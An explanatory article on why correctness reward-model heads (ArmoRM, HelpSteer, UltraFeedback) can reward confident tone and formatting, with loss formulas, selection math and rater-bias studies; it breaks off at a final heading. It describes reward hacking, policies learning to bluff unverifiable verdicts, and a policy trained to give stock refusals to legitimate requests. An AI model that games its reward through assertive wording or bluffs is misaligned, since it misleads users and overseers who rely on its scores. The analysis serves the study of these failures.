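# Correctness and factuality reward scores that respond to confident tone and formatting

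## How correctness and factuality scores are built and used

A reward model is trained to score answers to prompts. Developers use its scores to train another language model, called the policy, or to pick the best of several outputs. A single-score reward model gives one overall number and is usually trained on records of which of two answers people preferred. Other reward models give separate numbers for named qualities such as correctness, factuality or safety, and each of these outputs is called an attribute head. A correctness head should respond to whether an answer's claims are true, but it may also respond to how the answer is written.

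Suppose a user asks who discovered penicillin, and when. The correct answer is Alexander Fleming, in 1928. One response reads, "I'm not certain, but I think it was Louis Pasteur, perhaps around 1880." Another has a bold heading, a list giving Louis Pasteur as the discoverer and 1880 as the year, and a reference to a history of medicine. Both responses make the same two false claims. They differ in surface cues, which are features of how an answer is written (tone, length, lists, bold text, citations) that can change while its claims stay the same. The first response uses hedging, wording that expresses doubt or limits a claim. The second has more assertiveness, meaning that it presents its claims confidently, whether or not they are true.

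A correctness score should put both answers at the bottom of the scale, and it should not rise from the first version to the second. If any gap is justified, the hedged version should score higher, because its reader at least has a warning and because a citation that does not support the claim adds another falsehood.

### Two ways to train a reward model

The older method starts from comparisons. For a prompt $x$, an annotator prefers one answer, $y_c$ (chosen), to another, $y_r$ (rejected). The reward model $r_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable weights, gives each answer a number. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, turns the difference between the two numbers into a probability that people prefer the first answer:

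$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training then minimises the average surprise at the annotators' actual choices, over a dataset $D$ of comparisons:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)\Big]$$

If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, the model assigns the annotator's choice a probability of 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13, and training raises its score relative to the rejected answer's.

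The formula does not include the reason for a preference, or its strength unless the developer adds a term for it. It also determines only the differences between rewards for answers to the same prompt. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *HelpSteer2* that adding any function of the prompt to the reward leaves the loss unchanged, so an answer that scores 4 on one question is not necessarily better than an answer that scores 2 on another.

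The second method starts from ratings. An annotator gives a single answer $y$ a list of $k$ ratings, $\mathbf{r}$, one for each attribute. The backbone, which is the language model inside the reward model, turns the prompt and answer together ($x \oplus y$) into a vector of $d$ features, $f_\theta(x \oplus y)$. A matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns maps those features to $k$ predicted ratings, and training minimises the squared error:

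$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(\theta, W) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y,\mathbf{r})\sim D}\,\big\| W^\top f_\theta(x \oplus y) - \mathbf{r} \big\|_2^2$$

Each column of $W$ is one attribute head. If the annotator gave the Pasteur answer a 0 for correctness and the head predicts 1.5, that head adds 2.25 to the loss. These scores are on an absolute scale, so they are comparable across prompts. But the target is the annotator's rating, which reflects the truth only as far as the annotator got it right.

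### Inside ArmoRM

The best-documented design with many heads is ArmoRM, which Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) present in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. Its backbone is a Llama-3 model with 8 billion parameters, initialized from a reward model that other researchers had trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. The ArmoRM team froze the backbone, saved its features for each rated answer, and used ordinary linear regression on a CPU to fit a linear layer with 19 outputs, one for each attribute. No single dataset has ratings for all 19 attributes, so the loss skips the missing ones.

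ArmoRM's correctness head is a weighted sum of features that the backbone had already learned while predicting which answers people prefer, and the second stage cannot add a new feature for truth.

A user who wants to rank answers needs one number, and a second component, the gate, supplies the weights for it. The gate is a small network with three hidden layers. Its only input is the backbone's feature vector for the prompt, $f_\theta(x)$, and its output $g_\phi$ is a list of 19 non-negative weights that sum to 1. The final score is

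$$R(x,y) = g_\phi\big(f_\theta(x)\big)^\top \mathbf{r}'(x,y)$$

where $\mathbf{r}'$ holds the 19 head outputs after a correction for verbosity, with which most of them correlated strongly. The idea is that a prompt likely to draw unsafe answers should put weight on safety, and a maths question on helpfulness. The team trained the gate with the Bradley-Terry loss on ten preference datasets and kept everything else frozen, so human and model preferences shape the final score twice, once through the backbone and once through the weights.

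The gate depends only on the prompt, so two answers to the same question always get the same weights, and any difference between the scores of the two Pasteur answers must come from the heads. As a made-up example, if the gate puts 0.4 on correctness and 0.3 on truthfulness, and the assertive version gains 0.1 on each, its final score rises by 0.07. That is not a small change for ArmoRM, whose scores for better and worse answers typically differ by 0.02 to 0.10 according to *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the internals of reward models.

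RewardBench measures how often a reward model gives the better of two answers to a prompt the higher score. ArmoRM scored 89.0, against 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model that supplied its backbone. It gained most in Chat Hard, where a good answer competes with a better one (76.8 against 65.1), and nearly as much in reasoning, where the worse answer is wrong (97.3 against 86.4). The frozen features evidently held more information about correctness than the original single score reflected. However, some of the reasoning gain may come from the gate, whose training data included 80,000 pairs from a dataset on step-by-step mathematics.

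### Who supplies the labels

Three datasets supply most of the correctness and truthfulness labels in these designs. NVIDIA used human annotators to build two of them, *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) and *HelpSteer2*, which followed a year later with more raters per answer. The third, *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), uses ratings from GPT-4.

| Dataset | Attributes | Rater | Rated answers |
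|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer (2023) | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity (0 to 4) | About 200 people in the US, one per answer | 37,120 |
| HelpSteer2 (2024) | The same five (0 to 4) | About 1,000 people in the US, at least three per answer | 21,362 |
| UltraFeedback (2023) | Instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness (1 to 5) | GPT-4 | 255,864 |

ArmoRM uses HelpSteer and UltraFeedback together, and keeps HelpSteer's correctness and UltraFeedback's truthfulness as two heads because different judges rated them under different instructions.

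What counts as a bias depends on how each attribute is defined. In HelpSteer, correctness means that an answer includes all the pertinent facts without errors, and the HelpSteer2 guidelines call the attribute "Correctness/Completeness". A longer answer can thus legitimately earn a higher correctness rating by leaving less out. Tone is not a legitimate reason for a higher rating, since the HelpSteer2 correctness scale does not mention it. A 0 on that scale is for an answer whose information is all wrong, which describes both Pasteur answers. UltraFeedback's honesty attribute covers whether a model expresses uncertainty where it should, so an honesty head that responds to hedging is working as intended, provided that the hedges are on the doubtful claims.

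None of these ratings is a gold label, meaning a trusted record of whether an answer is correct, obtained independently of the reward model. Under the HelpSteer2 guidelines, annotators marked how confident they were in each correctness rating, using the lowest setting only when they could not verify key information. Wang and colleagues raised agreement between annotators on correctness from 0.47 to 0.79 (weighted Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement) through clearer guidelines, quality checks and the removal of disputed samples. This made the labels more consistent but not necessarily more accurate, because annotators can agree on a wrong rating.

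Cui and colleagues took some care over style by drawing answers from 17 models, including several sizes of the same model family, so that both good and bad answers would appear in the same family's style. They also had GPT-4 score four answers to each prompt side by side and write a rationale for each score. But they trained their reward model, UltraRM, on the average of each answer's four ratings. UltraRM therefore outputs a single score and has no separate truthfulness head, even though the dataset includes truthfulness labels.

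### From a score to a change in behaviour

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n. The policy generates $n$ answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score:

$$y_{\text{best}} = \arg\max_{y \in \{y_1,\dots,y_n\}} r_\theta(x,y)$$

Cui and colleagues illustrate best-of-n with UltraRM scores for answers to a question about what the @ symbol does in Python. The first sample was wrong and scored −0.73. The best of two was partly right and scored −0.10, and the best of sixteen explained the symbol properly and scored 0.42. Best-of-n worked as intended here. The middle answer was longer than the winner, which they take as a sign that UltraRM does not judge by length, but one example is weak evidence for that. When all $n$ answers are wrong in the same way, best-of-n still returns one of them, and which one depends on whatever else affects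 the score.

Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the policy itself. The policy $\pi$ generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, writes the objective in its usual form:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\, r_\theta(x,y) \,\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

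The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from that of the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. This keeps the policy from producing gibberish that scores well. The penalty treats changes in facts and changes in tone the same way.

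With attribute heads, someone has to choose how to combine the outputs. For HelpSteer2 the reward in PPO was

$$0.65 \times \text{helpfulness} + 0.8 \times \text{correctness} + 0.45 \times \text{coherence}$$

which the team then rescaled. They picked the weights that best separated good from bad answers on RewardBench. Correctness has the largest weight, so if an assertive rewrite gained one point from the correctness head, the policy would earn more by sounding sure than by becoming one point more helpful.

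Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. Researchers look for it by training a model or selecting its outputs to score well on one reward model, then checking the results with a better one. For this check, *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a 7-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences, which it calls a gold reward model. Such a model can share the weakness being tested, so its scores should not be treated as gold labels.

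### Other rewards that go by the name of correctness

Papers also use "correctness reward" for two different things. A rubric reward comes from a model that checks an answer against a written list of criteria. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) covers tasks that have no automatic check, using one component to write the rubric and another to judge the answer. The calculation can be simple. In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), the tool-use reward is the share of required criteria that the policy met, minus a penalty for breaking prohibitions on content.

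The other is a check against gold labels. *ProGuard* (2025) describes a model that classifies unsafe content. The correctness reward is 1 for the right safety classification and 0 for a wrong one. Format also counts, but through an explicit rule that gives no reward to an output without the required structure.

On the penicillin question, a check against gold labels would compare "Louis Pasteur" with "Alexander Fleming" and give both versions of the answer zero. A rubric with the item "names Alexander Fleming" should also fail both, though an item such as "cites a source" would give the assertive version credit. An attribute head computes a score from the backbone's features without using a reference answer or a rubric, so evidence about the other two kinds of reward applies to it only partly.

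### Why separate the scores at all

These models were designed with surface cues in mind, especially length. HelpSteer raises the concern that a model trained only on preferences would learn to favour long answers because they often win, and it labels each attribute separately in the hope of preventing this. HelpSteer2 explains that training a head to predict verbosity lets the model represent length separately from quality. The PPO reward described above then leaves verbosity out. ArmoRM is meant to make errors visible, so that if 60% of a high score came from length, a developer could see this and reduce that weight.

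Zhang and colleagues also argue that using several scores makes exploitation harder, because a policy has to do well on all of them together and gains little from a trick that raises one score but lowers another. This argument depends on the heads failing in different ways. If a confident tone raises the correctness, truthfulness and helpfulness scores at once, the policy faces no trade-off, and all three scores look good to a developer checking the breakdown by attribute.

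### Which designs are still in use

HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and ArmoRM date from 2023 and 2024. NVIDIA, which did the most to establish attribute ratings, has since moved away from them in its published training recipes. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) found that a model trained on helpfulness alone scored slightly better on RewardBench than one trained on all five attributes (93.0 against 92.4), and the reward model they released gives a single score. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA trained a generative reward model, a language model that writes out its reasoning before it scores. The stated reason is that such models generalise better than Bradley-Terry models and carry less risk of reward hacking. This comparison does not cover attribute heads. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes the same kind of judge, which reasons about the strengths and weaknesses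 of two answers, gives each a helpfulness score but no separate correctness score, and ranks them.

Researchers still train attribute heads. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues trained a Bradley-Terry head and a set of HelpSteer2 attribute heads on one shared backbone. *Pragma-VL* (2026), which is for models that take images and text, uses separate heads for helpfulness and harmlessness and combines their outputs with a small network. A policy trained with a single-head version learned to give stock refusals to both harmful and legitimate requests. This is some support for separating scores, though neither of the two heads in the full version measures correctness.

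Researchers still use ArmoRM, mostly as a measurement tool or an object of study. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) uses its helpfulness and honesty outputs as two separate measures. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) includes it among five reward models tested for social bias, and it is the only one of the five with a vector of attributes. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reuses UltraFeedback's rating prompts to produce new preference data. Much less information is available about the reward models inside closed commercial systems. Wang and colleagues complained in HelpSteer2 that most leading developers gave few details even about their preference data.

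## Why a head trained on correctness can learn tone and format: the theory

A correctness head can learn to respond to tone in four ways. Annotators may give confident answers higher correctness ratings, so the head learns their bias. The backbone's features may mix truth with style. Confident answers in the training data may usually be right, which makes it impossible to tell from the data whether correctness or confidence led to the high ratings. Or the head may be unable to check a claim, so its score can depend only on the wording. All four can happen at once, but they lead to different errors, and fixing one may not fix the others.

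### Ratings that already favour a confident tone

The best possible outcome of squared-error training is a head that predicts, for each answer, the average rating that annotators give to answers like it. Suppose annotators rate correctness as truth, $t$, plus a small bonus for assertiveness, $a$:

$$\text{rating} = t + 0.3a + \text{noise}$$

With unlimited data and a perfect backbone, the head's output approaches $t + 0.3a$, which minimizes the loss. If annotators give the hedged Pasteur answer a 0 and the assertive one a 1, a head that gives both a 0 has a higher loss than one that matches the annotators.

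Extra annotators average out the noise but leave the 0.3 in place if they share the bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes this point about biases that arise from shared working conditions. Checks based on agreement, like those for HelpSteer2, do not detect shared biases. Pairwise labels have the same weakness. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when a bias in annotators' comparisons produces a gap in the learned reward. They study agreement with a user's false beliefs, not tone, but similar reasoning should apply to other properties that annotators favour.

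If this is the cause, the bias should be visible in the labels before any training, and it should disappear when gold labels replace the ratings. Experiments on human raters can test whether people rate this way.

### Features that mix truth with style

Gold labels are not enough if the backbone lacks the right features. Suppose truth and assertiveness are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the only relevant feature in a frozen backbone is their sum, $t + a$. A backbone trained on preferences could end up with such a feature if people like both properties, because the Bradley-Terry loss needs only the total. Now fit a linear head to perfect truth labels. The best weight on the feature is

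$$\frac{\text{Cov}(t,\; t+a)}{\text{Var}(t+a)} = \frac{1}{2}$$

so the head outputs $0.5t + 0.5a$. It gives tone as much weight as truth, although no label ever favoured tone.

Real backbones start as language models with thousands of features, and there is good evidence that language models represent truth in a form that a linear head could use. In *DePass* (2025), linear classifiers trained to separate truthful from untruthful inputs using the hidden states of Llama and Qwen models often exceeded 90% accuracy in the middle-to-late layers. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) computes such a direction from only fifty labelled examples. In the earlier work it reviews, one study found that a truth direction carried over between domains of fact, but another found that classifiers transferred only between similar tasks, and concluded that language models encode several notions of truthfulness.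 The second finding matters more here because a correctness head has to cover history, code and medical advice with a single column of weights.

*PAIR* (2026) reports the worst result for hidden-state features. In its test, an agent's earlier turns contain an error, and a candidate next turn either continues from the error or repairs it. All three classifiers trained on hidden states scored at or below chance because they ranked the consistent but wrong turns above the repairs. A classifier trained on attention patterns did well. Because the researchers designed this stress test to set consistency against correctness, it doesn't show how often ordinary heads fail.

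None of these three papers examined a reward model's backbone. ArmoRM's reasoning results suggest that preference training leaves some information about truth intact. If mixed features nonetheless cause the bias, it should persist when developers switch to gold labels but keep the backbone frozen, and it should shrink when they also train the backbone.

### Data in which confident answers are usually right

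If every confident answer in a training set is correct and every hedged answer is wrong, a head that outputs $t$ and a head that outputs $a$ give every training example the same score. Their losses are therefore equal, and any mixture of the two whose weights sum to 1 has the same loss. The two heads would score the assertive Pasteur answer differently, but the training set has no confident answer that is wrong.

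Machine-learning researchers call this problem causal confusion. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) illustrates it with CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always on the right. Agents trained on it can learn to run to the right instead of to get the coin. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) found the same kind of failure in learned rewards. On three benchmark tasks, rewards trained on large amounts of preference data had high test accuracy but led to poor policies. Those rewards were single scores for agents in simulated environments, so the result shows that the failure happens but not how common it is for text.

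Validation on held-out answers from the same source will not reveal this error, because those answers contain the same correlation between tone and correctness. Testing on new data will reveal it if the data includes confident wrong answers and hedged right ones. Real datasets contain some of both, so the head usually confuses tone with correctness only partially. But tone is much easier to compute from the text than truth, and a head with only a rough estimate of truth still lowers its loss by also using tone.

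### Claims that the scorer cannot check

A head receives only the prompt and the answer. It has no search engine, and no source document unless the prompt includes one. A backbone of moderate size probably holds enough history to reject Louis Pasteur. But suppose an answer states that a company's revenue rose by 14% in a quarter that ended after the backbone's training. A version with 41% looks just as plausible, so the head's best prediction for both is the average rating of similar-looking answers. If confident answers have a higher average rating, a confident tone raises the score of both versions.

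More varied training data would not solve this, because the missing information is outside the model. Tone should therefore affect the score most where the backbone has the least information, and less once the source is in the prompt.

One experiment probably supports this less than it first seems to. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) had four reward models score answers to maths problems with the question removed. For one model, on the harder of two problem sets, best-of-n accuracy peaked at 4 samples and was 6 percentage points lower at 256. Accuracy did not decline like this when the model saw the question. However, the decline also nearly vanished when the researchers masked the question but kept the usual input format, so the unfamiliar format probably caused it, not the missing information.

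### How selection enlarges a small bias

A bias that looks minor on a test set can take over once developers select for high scores. Consider a head with the output

$$s = 0.8t + 0.6a$$

On a reference dataset, truth and assertiveness are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The variance of $s$ is $0.64 + 0.36 = 1$, and its correlation with truth is 0.8, which most developers would consider good.

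Now one policy generates 16 answers to one prompt. All 16 draw on the same knowledge, so truth varies little, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Tone varies as freely as before. The variance of the score among these answers is

$$\text{Var}(s) = 0.8^2 \times 0.2^2 + 0.6^2 \times 1^2 = 0.0256 + 0.36 = 0.3856$$

and its standard deviation is 0.621. The largest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.77 on average, so the winning answer's score exceeds the mean by about $1.77 \times 0.621 = 1.10$. For normal variables, the expected change in each ingredient is its covariance with the score, divided by the score's variance, times that gain:

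$$\Delta t = \frac{0.8 \times 0.2^2}{0.3856} \times 1.10 \approx 0.09 \qquad\qquad \Delta a = \frac{0.6 \times 1^2}{0.3856} \times 1.10 \approx 1.71$$

The winner is far more assertive than the average answer but barely more accurate. Picking by truth alone would have raised $t$ by $1.77 \times 0.2 = 0.35$, so the head achieves about a quarter of the possible improvement. The head's weights are the same as on the reference data, but its score has a correlation of 0.26 with truth among these 16 answers.

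*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the general rule for a score that is the sum of a true quantity and independent noise. Selection pressure divides between the two in proportion to their variances. In the example, truth accounts for 0.0256 of the total variance of 0.3856, so it receives about 7% of the selection pressure.

Reinforcement learning also moves tone further than truth. Shapira and colleagues prove that light optimisation shifts the average of any property of the answers in proportion to its covariance with the reward among the starting model's answers. Here the covariances are 0.032 for truth and 0.6 for assertiveness, so tone moves about 19 times as far as truth, the same ratio as in best-of-16. Their results also imply that optimisation amplifies a bias in the reward but does not create one, and that there is nothing to amplify if the starting model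 always or never shows the behaviour. For example, if the starting model words every answer in the same tone, the head has no differences in tone to select on.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The result in this example comes mostly from the small spread of truth within a prompt. The table changes only that number.

| Standard deviation of truth within a prompt | Rise in truth | Rise in assertiveness | Share of the possible rise in truth |
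|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.09 | 1.71 | 26% |
| 0.44 | 0.39 | 1.52 | 51% |
| 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.06 | 80% |

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) used GPT-5 to score answers to 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The scores correlated 0.47 with reference quality labels across all answers but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt, and choosing the best of four by score captured 21% of the possible gain. Differences between answers to the same prompt made up 19% of the variance in the reference labels, which corresponds to the table's middle row. GPT-5 was judging general quality, and part of the problem was coarse scoring that left two thirds of the pairs tied, so these figures don't measure the effect of tone. They show that a judge's scores can correlate reasonably well with quality overall but only weakly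 among the answers it has to choose between.

HelpSteer2 is closer to the bottom row. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, found that almost none of the variation in HelpSteer2's human helpfulness ratings was between prompts, so answers to the same prompt differ a great deal in quality. But 34% to 64% of the variation in the scores of six reward models was between prompts. Three of those six scores came from attribute heads for helpfulness, including ArmoRM's. Best-of-n doesn't use the between-prompt part of a score, because it only compares answers to the same prompt.

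Truth still rises a little in this example. Gui and colleagues prove that it keeps rising at any $n$ when the error is normal and independent of truth. But if the error has heavy tails, meaning that extreme errors are fairly common, the very highest scores come mostly from error, and the winner's expected quality falls back to that of a random answer. Even normal errors can push it below random if they vary most among the worst answers. Tone could behave like that if a policy's right answers are all plainly worded and its wrong ones range from apologetic to emphatic. In practice, Gui and colleagues found such declines to be rare. They tested learned, mostly single-score reward models on tasks with checkable answers, and the declines all occurred in code generation. At these sample sizes, a biased score more often diverts some of the selection effort to something other than truth.

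### The proxy compression hypothesis

An April 2026 survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, puts such failures into a general framework that it calls the proxy compression hypothesis. What developers want depends on a rich set of features $z$, such as truthfulness, tone and safety. The evaluator reduces them to a score:

$$e(x,y) = C(z;\, x,y)$$

The compression $C$ gives many different answers the same score, and those answers form an equivalence class. In the example above, two answers are in the same class whenever they have the same value of $0.8t + 0.6a$, so 4 extra points of assertiveness make up for a loss of 3 points of truth.

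The survey attributes reward hacking to three forces. First, compression creates blind spots. Second, optimisation pushes the policy towards the high-scoring answers that are easiest to produce, and emphatic phrasing is easier to produce than knowledge. Third, the evaluator and the policy adapt to each other over repeated rounds of training and can settle on shared blind spots. The survey calls cues simple enough to survive the compression "survivor features", and it lists authoritative tone and formatting among the artifacts that policies exploit.

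The hypothesis organises known failures well, but it is not a theorem. It does not specify $C$, so we cannot use it to predict which cue will survive or how much weight it will have. The survey calls reward hacking an inevitable consequence of optimising through such a bottleneck. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) objects that compression alone does not prove this, because a single number can preserve exactly the ordering that a task needs. The objection is sound, since a head that output $t$ alone would reduce a long answer to one number without rewarding tone.

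The survey also counts multi-head designs such as ArmoRM as a remedy, on the grounds that a list of scores compresses less than one score. Multiple heads help with trade-offs between attributes, but the correctness head still has to summarise every claim in the answer with one number. Biased labels or uncheckable claims distort that number just as they would distort a single overall score.

### When confidence is honest evidence

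A head's use of tone is sometimes justified. People tend to hedge when they are unsure, and language models do so to some extent, so confident wording can be a sign that the writer knows the answer. How reliable that sign is depends on calibration, which is how closely a writer's stated confidence matches how often the writer is right.

Suppose half the answers in a dataset are confident and 80% of those are right, while the other half are hedged and 50% of those are right. A head that cannot check the claims and ignores tone should score every answer 0.65, for a mean squared error of 0.228. A head that scores confident answers 0.8 and hedged ones 0.5 lowers the error to 0.205. A reader who also could not check the claims would do well to rely on the second head's scores.

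Selection can also benefit when more assertive answers tend to be truer. If truth and assertiveness have a correlation of 0.5 among the 16 samples in the earlier example, best-of-16 raises truth by 0.23, two thirds of the possible gain, instead of 0.09. But if the policy's most assertive answers tend to be its least true, with a correlation below about −0.27, choosing by this score makes answers less true than choosing at random.

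This defence applies when a writer's knowledge determines the tone, but not when someone rewrites a hedged answer in an assertive style, since the rewrite adds no evidence about who discovered penicillin.

The correlation between a cue and correctness also disappears when training rewards the policy for using the cue. Suppose the policy in the example above learns to word every answer confidently without becoming more accurate. Tone then no longer distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, and the head still scores the answers at 0.8 although 65% of them are right.

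Economists have studied this process in credit scores and search rankings. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, model the signal that a decision-maker sees as

$$x = \eta + m\,w\,\gamma$$

where $\eta$ is what the signal would be without any incentive, $\gamma$ is how readily a given person inflates it, $m$ is how easy it is to inflate in general, and $w$ is the weight that the decision-maker puts on it. A larger $w$ makes the second term larger, and $x$ then reveals less about $\eta$. In their illustration, data from before anyone games the rule support a weight of 1. People adapt, the decision-maker re-estimates, and the process may settle at 0.7. The best weight is lower still, perhaps 0.6, because a smaller reward for the signal leaves it more honest. By analogy, a developer who retrains a correctness head on the policy's latest answers should give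 confidence even less weight than those answers seem to justify. A policy does not scheme as a borrower might, but training reinforces whatever scores well, with a similar effect.

A signal can stay reliable despite incentives to fake it if sending it is harder or riskier for those who have less of the real quality. Frankel and Kartik trace this condition to the economist Michael Spence. Confident wording does not meet it, because a false sentence is as easy to phrase firmly as a true one. A penalty for confident errors would make it riskier to phrase false sentences firmly, but only where the errors can be detected.

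Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, worked out how large an unchecked reward can be before a policy starts to bluff. In one of their tasks, a model judges whether a Python function is correct. The verdict "correct" earns $b$ without any check. The verdict "buggy" earns $r$ if the model also supplies an input on which the function fails, which it manages with probability $p$. On a buggy function, the bluff pays $b$ every time and the honest attempt pays $pr$ on average, so honesty should survive when

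$$\frac{p\,r}{b} > 1$$

One of their code models started with $p = 0.735$, so the reward for a verified answer had to be at least 1.36 times the reward for an unverifiable one. Across seven conditions in logic, code and school mathematics, no run above the threshold ended in wholesale bluffing. Runs below it collapsed unless training raised the success rate in time. Setting the ratio too high caused a different error. At a ratio of 3, two code models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

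These rewards came from programmed checks, not from an attribute head. If a head gives extra points for assertiveness on claims it cannot check, those points act as $b$, but how many points real heads give has to be measured. In one of the logic tasks, a linear classifier fitted before training could still read the right answer from the model's hidden states after its honesty had collapsed, so the model had kept information that its verdicts no longer conveyed.

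## Do people rate confident answers as more factual?

If annotators give confident answers higher correctness ratings, a correctness head will learn to do the same, however good its backbone is. In the most direct experiment on this, *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models answer in different tones and crowdworkers mark the errors, then checked the answers for errors themselves. They tested human labels, not a reward model, but a factuality head learns from this kind of label.

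The prompts asked for a summary of a news article, a product description or instructions for an everyday task. Except in the baseline, a style instruction preceded each prompt. One told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", as if it knew the topic very well. Another told it to be cautious, defensive and uncertain, as if the topic were unfamiliar. Two more asked for complex or simple language. The crowdworkers saw the answers but not the style instructions.

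Five models produced 1,500 answers in total. One group of crowdworkers rated overall quality from 1 to 5. A second group marked whether each answer contained any of seven kinds of error, including factual errors. A third rated assertiveness and complexity, and their ratings confirmed that the instructions had changed the tone as intended. The instructions might also have changed how many errors the models made, so the authors annotated 300 examples for each error type to estimate the true rates.

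### Crowdworkers missed most errors in assertive answers

The table gives the share of answers marked as containing a factual error, leaving out answers in which the model refused the request.

| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Authors | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 5.4 |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 16.1 |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 22.3 |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 19.9 |
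| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 14.3 |

Crowdworkers marked factual errors about three times as often in cautious answers as in assertive ones, but the authors found about twice as many in the assertive ones. For every 100 cautious answers in which the authors found a factual error, the crowdworkers marked about 57, compared with 9 for assertive answers. These figures may overstate how many of the errors the crowdworkers caught, because some of their marks may have been on correct answers. The complexity of the language did not significantly affect how often they marked factual errors.

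Suppose a head is trained on the crowdworkers' labels to predict the probability that an answer is free of factual errors, and it can detect the answer's tone but can't check its claims. To fit those labels, it would output 0.929 for cautious answers and 0.978 for assertive ones. According to the authors' annotations, the correct outputs are 0.875 and 0.754. The head would therefore add about 0.05 for an assertive tone when it should subtract about 0.12.

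Ignorance of the topic explains only some of the missed errors. Crowdworkers marked 2.6% of assertive answers as misrepresenting information from the prompt, which was on their screen, while the authors marked 19.3%. Crowdworkers also found repetition in only 1.2% of assertive answers, compared with the authors' 10.5%, although spotting repetition requires no knowledge of the topic.

Lack of time probably contributed to the bias. Annotators were told to check facts with Wikipedia or Google, but they were paid £0.60 per pair of answers, and the median worker earned over £13 an hour. At that rate, the median worker took less than three minutes to read two answers and check both for seven kinds of error. The HelpSteer2 annotators worked under stricter guidelines, so their bias may be smaller, although their high agreement with each other does not show this.

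### Whether tone or content made the difference

The authors' error rates come from small samples. Their percentages are consistent with 6 errors in 48 cautious answers, 12 in 59 baseline answers and 14 in 57 assertive ones. With so few answers, it is quite possible that tone had no effect on the true error rate. The main finding would still hold if so, because the crowdworkers should then have marked errors equally often in cautious and assertive answers. Their marks would be right only if cautious answers contained about three times as many errors as assertive ones, and a difference that large is very unlikely to have been missed by chance.

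A bigger problem is that Hosking and colleagues served as the experts themselves. They knew the hypothesis and may have searched the assertive answers harder for errors. They concede that their annotations are not strictly unbiased. Independent fact-checkers would have been better, though they too would have seen the tone of each answer.

The cautious instruction also changed the content of the answers. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, and the authors attribute the lower true error rate to this. Refusals rose from 3.5% of baseline answers to 24% of cautious ones. The comparison excludes refusals, and including them does not change the conclusions much, but the remaining answers still differ in content. For a prompt about how to make sloe gin, one model's cautious answer claimed little knowledge of it and described how to make ordinary gin instead. The assertive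 answer gave a recipe that starts by boiling the berries with sugar and water.

Unlike the two Pasteur answers, these answers make different claims, so some of the marks against cautious answers may reflect annoyance at an unhelpful reply rather than a reaction to hedging. A second analysis reduces this worry a little, because answers that the third group rated as more assertive received fewer error marks whether or not the model had a tone instruction. But those differences in tone were not randomly assigned, and a model that writes assertively may also write better answers.

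A cleaner experiment would change the wording and leave the claims alone. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) randomly gives each explanation a hedged, neutral or confident tone, regardless of whether it contains an error, by swapping words such as "might" and "definitely". The researchers check that the swaps do not change other surface features such as length. Citing earlier studies, they treat it as well established that confident wording raises trust even in wrong answers. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) uses a similar method to study how people adjust their beliefs after reading fact-checking answers. It adds phrases such as "I'm not sure" or "Undoubtedly" while keeping the content and level of detail fixed. If annotators rated the correctness of answers edited in this way, the difference in ratings between tones would directly estimate the bonus for assertiveness in the labels.

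### An answer to the wrong question

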